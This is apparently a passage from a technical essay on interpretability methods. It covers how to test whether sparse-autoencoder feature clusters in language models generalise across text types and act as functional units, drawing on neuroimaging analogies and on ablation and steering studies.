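1. Collect equal amounts of code, dialogue and scientific text, and randomly divide the documents of each kind into two halves.
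2. Keep only features that fire often enough in all six halves to give stable values of phi, and report how many that excludes.
3. Cluster the features separately on each half, with the same model, SAE, window, algorithm and number of clusters.
4. Compute the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the two halves of each kind of text, then between halves of different kinds.

Researchers could interpret the result as in the comparison between models proposed earlier. If the ARI is 0.8 between two halves of code and 0.75 between code and dialogue, one map serves both about equally well. If the ARI between code and dialogue is only 0.3, the clusters depend heavily on the text.

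With enough text, even a trivial difference between corpora will be statistically significant, so the size of the drop matters more than its p-value. Comparing clusters from code in two programming languages would help in judging that size. If they differ as much as clusters from code and dialogue do, the broad type of text has no special importance.

A low ARI between corpora could also arise because small changes in phi lead the algorithm to a very different division. Researchers could check for this with a test based on Luo and Constable's approach. They would form one set of clusters on mixed text, keep it fixed, and measure on new documents of each type how much higher phi is within clusters than between them. They should compare pairs of features that fire about equally often, as in the similarity-matched test. If phi is higher within the fixed clusters than between them in all three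 kinds of text, one map may still be adequate despite a low ARI. If this is true of some clusters only in code, researchers can name those clusters instead of rejecting the whole map.

Both comparisons leave out features that fire in only one kind of text, which may include much of the code lobe. These features can't change groups between corpora because they have no co-activation to measure outside that kind of text.

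## What shows that a cluster works as a unit?

A cluster can recur in every kind of text and still be only a list of features that respond to the same material. The names researchers give clusters often suggest a function. "Mathematics and code" could mean that the features fire on such text, or that the model uses them to calculate and write programs. Li and colleagues labelled their lobes by counting which lobe ranked first for each type of document, which supports only the claim that the features fire on such text.

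### From activity to function

Brain researchers take the same step when they see activity in a region and conclude that the person was using the mental process usually associated with it. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this reverse inference. He gives the example of a rat study in which the striatum, a region often linked to reward, was more active when the rats suckled pups than after a dose of cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine. That would follow only if nothing but reward activated the striatum.

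Most imaging experiments show that a process activates a region, and the reverse does not follow logically. Activity can still be evidence for the process, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. If $L$ means that a task involves language and $A$ that a region is active, then

$$P(L \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid L)\,P(L)}{P(A \mid L)\,P(L) + P(A \mid \text{not } L)\,P(\text{not } L)}$$

Poldrack estimated these probabilities for Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 comparisons between experimental conditions, and counted how many showed activity in a 20-millimetre cube there.

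| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others. Seeing activity should therefore raise the probability that a task involves language from 50% to 69%, or from 10% to only 20% for somebody who started out more doubtful. The ratio of the two rates, 2.3, is the Bayes factor, and by a common convention anything below 3 is weak evidence.

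Smaller regions were more selective. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. The part of the frontal lobe that researchers often equate with Broca's area is about the size of a 27-millimetre cube, so many published inferences probably rest on weak evidence. The database's categories are also coarse. "Language" covers grammar, speech and word meaning, which a study may need to distinguish.

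The same calculation applies to a lobe. Suppose the code lobe ranks first in 90% of code blocks and 15% of other blocks. The Bayes factor is 6, much higher than for Broca's area. But if only 5% of the text is code, a block in which the lobe ranks first has only a 24% chance of being code. Researchers can measure these rates directly by running labelled text through the model, without relying on a database of other people's experiments.

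Even a perfectly selective lobe would show only what type of document the model is reading. A page of a mathematics textbook, for example, may contain many symbols but nothing to calculate. To test whether a cluster is related to calculation, researchers would need passages that contain the same symbols but differ in whether the model has to calculate anything.

### One name for different regions

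Two researchers who use the same name may not mean the same piece of brain. Bohland, Bokil and colleagues (2009), in *The Brain Atlas Concordance Problem*, applied eight anatomical labelling schemes to a single brain. For every pair of regions from different schemes, they calculated the overlap in both directions:

$$P(i \mid j) = \frac{|i \cap j|}{|j|}$$

One measure of overlap is the share of region $j$ that lies inside region $i$. An atlas from the International Consortium for Brain Mapping (ICBM) has a region called "Superior Temporal", and AAL has one called "Superior Temporal Gyrus". The ICBM region contains 71% of the AAL region, but the AAL region contains only 33% of the ICBM region. A slightly larger share of the ICBM region, 36%, lies in AAL's "Middle Temporal Gyrus". On average, a region overlapped about five regions in each of the other schemes.

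Bohland and colleagues also compared whole maps, using random parcellations with the same numbers of regions as a baseline. By the adjusted Rand index, many pairs of atlases agreed no better than random maps. That index gives a lower score when one map subdivides another's regions, so they devised one that was more tolerant of subdivision, and by that measure most pairs agreed better than random maps. The exceptions mainly involved maps based on the older Talairach atlas, one of which labelled only about a quarter of the grey matter. Some of the disagreement came from errors in aligning the atlases with the test brain, and the study did not separate these errors from differences in how the atlases define regions.

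Researchers also disagree about what to call some brain networks. For *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale brain network nomenclature* (Uddin, Betzel and colleagues, 2023), a committee of brain mappers asked colleagues to name the networks in 93 pictures, mixed with 7 decoys. More than 90% gave the same name to the clearest pictures of the visual network, the default network and the network for touch and movement. For one of the least clear pictures, only 22% of those who responded gave the most common answer, "salience network". Uddin and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to name networks by anatomy, partly because functional names imply "an unnecessarily strong degree of structure-function correspondence".

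Several members of that committee later helped to build software that measures the overlap between networks instead of settling their names. Kong, Spreng and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A network correspondence toolbox for quantitative evaluation of novel neuroimaging results*. The software computes the Dice coefficient between a new map and the networks of 23 published atlases, and tests each overlap against rotated maps. They found that the "salience" networks in four atlases lie in largely different places. Atlases also use different names for one set of frontal and parietal regions, calling it the "frontoparietal", "control" or "central executive" network.

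Researchers can't name feature clusters by anatomy, but they can number them and publish the list of members. Suppose two studies of the same SAE each report a "code" cluster, one with 8,000 features and the other with 400, all of which are among the 8,000. If ablating the 400 features stops the model from closing brackets, that is little evidence about the other 7,600. Reporting that the clusters share 100% of the small one and 5% of the large one is more informative than reporting a Dice coefficient of 0.10, which would show that the clusters differ but not that one lies inside the other.

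### Switching groups of features off and on

In a language model, unlike in brain imaging, researchers can change a cluster's activity and see whether the model's answers change as the name predicts. The most direct example is *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers formed groups of features in Gemma 2 2B, the model in which Li and colleagues found their lobes, but used single prompts instead of a large collection of text:

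1. They gave the model a prompt with three completed examples, such as the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, followed by an unfinished sentence about the capital of China.
2. They ran an SAE with 16,384 features at each layer and kept the features that were among the five strongest on at least one token.
3. They linked a feature to one in the next layer if their strengths correlated above 0.9 across the tokens of the prompt.
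4. They removed features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, then removed any feature left without links.
5. They called each remaining set of features joined by a chain of links a component.

The threshold of 0.9 is less strict than it looks, because a prompt has only a few dozen tokens. If two features fire only on the token "China" in a prompt, their correlation is 1, even if they respond to different things in other prompts. Each layer also passes much of its activation vector on to the next, so a chain of linked features may be a single piece of information that each layer's SAE describes again.

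To find out which components matter, Deng and colleagues ablated each one and compared the model's probabilities for the next token before ($p_k$) and after ($q_k$), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

A component's measured effect is zero if nothing changes. Two or three components per prompt typically had a much larger effect than the rest. The researchers then chose by hand which ones stood for a concept, such as China, and which for a relation, such as "capital city of".

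They first tried to choose components by reading descriptions of the features, which GPT-4o mini had written from passages that activate each feature. These descriptions were often unreliable. No component from the prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, components for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland, and some components for translation into a particular language were described as being about programming. A useful cluster could therefore get the wrong name if it is named from such descriptions.

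For the country questions, the researchers relied on the effects of ablation instead. The model normally gives Beijing a probability of 97% as the capital of China. Without the China component, its top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw and Rome, which are still capitals, but of other countries. In the other tasks, no single component had such a clear effect, so the researchers combined several.

### Steering towards a chosen answer

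In the main experiment, Deng and colleagues ablated the component for a concept in the question and amplified the component for a different concept. For example, when they ablated the China component, amplified the Nigeria component and asked for the main language of China, the model answered English. The questions were worded differently from the prompts used to produce the components. The table shows how often the model gave the intended new answer.

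| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, currency or language of 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of 11 words into Spanish, French or German | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Five changes to 8 verbs, such as past tense or first letter | 48% | 23% | 19% |

In the larger Gemma 2 9B, the rates for countries were 93%, 97% and 92%. The researchers amplified the components by whatever amount gave the highest success rate, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic. Changing the country worked 96% of the time when they raised each feature to a tenth of its maximum strength, but 54% of the time at a fifth and 22% at a quarter. In 12 of the 270 changes of country, the old answer was also right for the new country (France and Germany both use the euro, for instance), but that is too few to affect the result much.

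The average for verbs combines very different results. Steering towards "first letter" worked 81% of the time and towards capitalisation 31%, but it never worked for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense. Deng and colleagues suggest that a component works by promoting a definite set of tokens, such as currencies or French words, and that no such set exists for synonyms. Some components may also have the wrong label. When the researchers steered towards the past tense of "sink", the model produced "sought" and "slid", so the component may stand for words that begin with s.

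They also ablated the components for one task and tested the model on all three tasks. In the unedited model, every figure in the next table would be 100%. When the ablated and tested tasks are the same, the figures exclude questions about the ablated combination.

| Components ablated | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
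| Verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The components for countries and translation are fairly specific, but those for verbs damage everything, which may partly explain the poor steering results for verbs. Most failed attempts to change a verb relation produced irrelevant or unintelligible text, whereas failed attempts for countries usually produced a correct fact about the wrong country.

Finally, the researchers repeated the country task with only the most influential feature from each component. Success fell from 96% to 83% for concepts, from 93% to 83% for relations and from 90% to 75% for both. They conclude that a population of features represents each concept. The group clearly helps, but one feature produces most of the effect. A stricter comparison would tune the amplification separately for single features. It would also add randomly chosen features to each one, to test whether the improvement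 depends on the other members of the component or whether any additional features would produce it.

The steering results are strong evidence that the successful components carry information about a particular country or relation, because general damage is unlikely to make a model answer Abuja when the question is about China. They are weaker evidence about a component's boundaries, because Deng and colleagues did not compare their components with random groups, or with groups that had some members replaced by similar features from outside. Other components from the same prompt had little effect, which is a partial control, but they differed in size and strength.

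Researchers can also group features by their roles from the start. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) traces many circuits, the parts of a model that produce particular behaviours, and merges their features into supernodes. It then clusters features by how often they share a supernode. For prompts that continue an increasing sequence, one group recognises opening brackets and another recognises repeated context. Such groups should be closer to working units than groups of features that fire together. But the evidence so far consists of examples, and which features share a supernode depends on how the method merges them.

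### Communities of weight matrices

A second study, *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025), uses the vocabulary of brain modules. Its modules are a model's weight matrices, the tables of learned numbers in the attention and MLP layers, so the study tested parts of the model's structure rather than clusters of features.

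The researchers studied three related models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used ChatGPT 3.5 to label each question in 174 multiple-choice datasets with the cognitive skills it requires, chosen from a list of 53 that includes planning and empathy. They then pruned the models separately for each dataset, removing the weights that mattered least, and recorded how much of each weight matrix remained. The datasets thus linked skills to matrices, and the researchers used the Louvain algorithm to find communities of skills that depend on the same matrices and communities of matrices that serve similar skills.

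The communities of skills did not match the four textbook categories of memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index stayed at chance level, between about −0.05 and 0.08, for every model and degree of pruning. However, the communities of matrices did differ in their mix of skills, so the mismatch doesn't mean that the model has no organisation. It could also arise because ChatGPT labelled the skills poorly.

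Bhandari and colleagues intervened by training the models further on datasets that matched a community's skills. They trained either the matching community of matrices, a random set of the same size with the same types of matrix from nearby layers, or all the matrices. Training all of them gave the highest accuracy. The matching community changed more than the random set, but training it gave no higher accuracy. Without the random set, any gain from training the community could have been mistaken for evidence of specialisation.

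This is evidence against using the communities to decide which parts of a model to train. It is weaker evidence about which parts the model already uses, because a matrix that contributes nothing to a skill may still be able to learn it. Ablating the communities and the random sets, without further training, would be a more direct test of what the model already uses.

### When ablation misses a real unit

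A cluster may do what its name describes even if ablating it changes nothing. If either of two clusters can supply the fact that Paris is the capital of France, removing one has no effect because the other still supplies it, and only removing both shows that they matter. Méloux and colleagues cite evidence for such a "hydra effect" in language models, in which other pathways preserve a behaviour after a part that seems important is ablated. They consider this a general problem for causal methods, since several incompatible explanations can each pass an intervention test.

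Researchers can ablate clusters in pairs, but the 814 clusters that Bhalla and colleagues found form about 331,000 pairs, and this method would still miss a third cluster that acts as a backup. A negative result is more convincing if other evidence, such as an attribution graph, shows no alternative route.

Information can also bypass the features. When Deng and colleagues tried their method on transcoders, steering between languages worked only about 27% of the time. For some prompts, they could ablate nearly all of the most active features without changing the answer. They attribute this partly to the error term, the part of the signal that the transcoder doesn't reproduce.

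How researchers treat that error affects the result. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts only the contributions of the chosen features $S$ from the activation vector $h$:

$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i$$

This leaves the error in place, so any information in it still reaches later layers. Deng and colleagues instead replaced the whole vector with the SAE's edited reconstruction, which discards the error. This method needs a baseline that uses the SAE's unedited reconstruction, because a loss of accuracy could otherwise come from poor reconstruction rather than from ablating the cluster. In their specificity test, ablating the country components left accuracy on verbs at 100%, which suggests that the replacement alone did little harm there.

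### When ablation exaggerates

A large enough edit will impair a model on almost any task. Each lobe that Li and colleagues found contains thousands of features, so ablating a whole lobe would probably ruin the model's output whether or not the lobe works as a unit. Ablating a few very active features can have the same effect. In preliminary tests by Deng and colleagues, ablating features that fire on many tokens made the output incoherent.

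Even ablating a single feature can give misleading results, because features sometimes cancel each other out. Suppose two features add (5, 3) and (5, −3) to an activation vector with two entries, for a total of (10, 0). Ablating the first leaves (5, −3), with a second entry that was never there in normal operation. Any harm from that −3 comes from the edit and does not show what the first feature does.

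*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* provides evidence that this happens in real models. In the most affected models, the features with the largest ablation effects included many of the unstable ones that reconstruct the dominant component of the activations. When the researchers kept that component intact and removed only the rest of each feature's contribution, 88% to 100% of the average harm remained in the four models tested, which suggests that little of the harm comes from losing part of the component. This fits the explanation that ablation upsets a balance between features. If a cluster boundary separates two features that cancel each other, both clusters could look important even though ablating the two features together might do little harm.

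### A fair comparison

The obvious control is to ablate random groups of the same size. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) also matches the groups on how often and how strongly their features fire. In one test of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, ablating nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating each of 20 matched random groups instead left accuracy at 93.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points.

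The researchers tested whether the random groups' average differed from the result for the selected features. With enough random groups, a set only slightly more harmful than average would pass that test. A better test is to count how many random groups do at least as much damage as the selected features, as in the earlier comparison with randomised networks. The gap in this example is about 19 standard deviations, so the choice of test hardly matters, but it could for most clusters.

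The random features compared with a cluster should be as active as the cluster on the texts used in the test. Matching on overall frequency is not enough for a cluster tied to one kind of text. In the SAE that Li and colleagues used, 41 of about 16,000 features fire on an average token, so a random group of 100 has about 0.26 active features per token. A cluster of 100 code features might have ten active on a token of code. Ablating the random group would then remove almost nothing, and ablating the cluster would easily have the larger effect. Matching the length of the vector that each ablation removes would also help, because two groups with equal activity can still change the model's state by different amounts.

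Claims about specialisation need the same care. Neuropsychologists look for double dissociations, in which damage to one region impairs one ability, damage to another region impairs a second, and each leaves the other ability intact. This rules out the possibility that one task is simply easier to disrupt. When researchers cluster features by co-activation, though, much of this pattern follows from the clustering method. Ablating features that fire only on code cannot harm performance on prose, because those features are already at zero there. The table gives invented figures for the increase in a model's prediction error.

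| Features ablated | Increase on code | Increase on prose |
|---|---|---|
| Code cluster | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Random features, equally active on each kind of text | 0.55 | 0.02 |

The first row alone would suggest that the cluster is a module for code. The second row shows that almost any group of features active on code has the same effect, so it matters little which of these features the cluster contains. It would matter if the random groups raised the error on code by only 0.10. The comparison would be stricter if the random features came from other clusters and had decoder directions close to those of the code cluster.

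One could also test whether a cluster's features depend on one another by splitting the cluster in half at random, ablating each half separately, and comparing the sum of the two effects with the effect of ablating both together. If the features contribute independently, the sum should roughly equal the joint effect. If each half can replace the other, the joint effect will be larger than the sum. If the model needs both halves, removing either may do nearly all the damage, so the joint effect will be smaller than the sum.

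Nobody appears to have tried this test on feature clusters, and it would need a control. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, for example, so the joint effect of two independent halves can look too small. Splitting random groups with a similar total effect in the same way would show how much of the apparent departure from independence comes from the scale of measurement.
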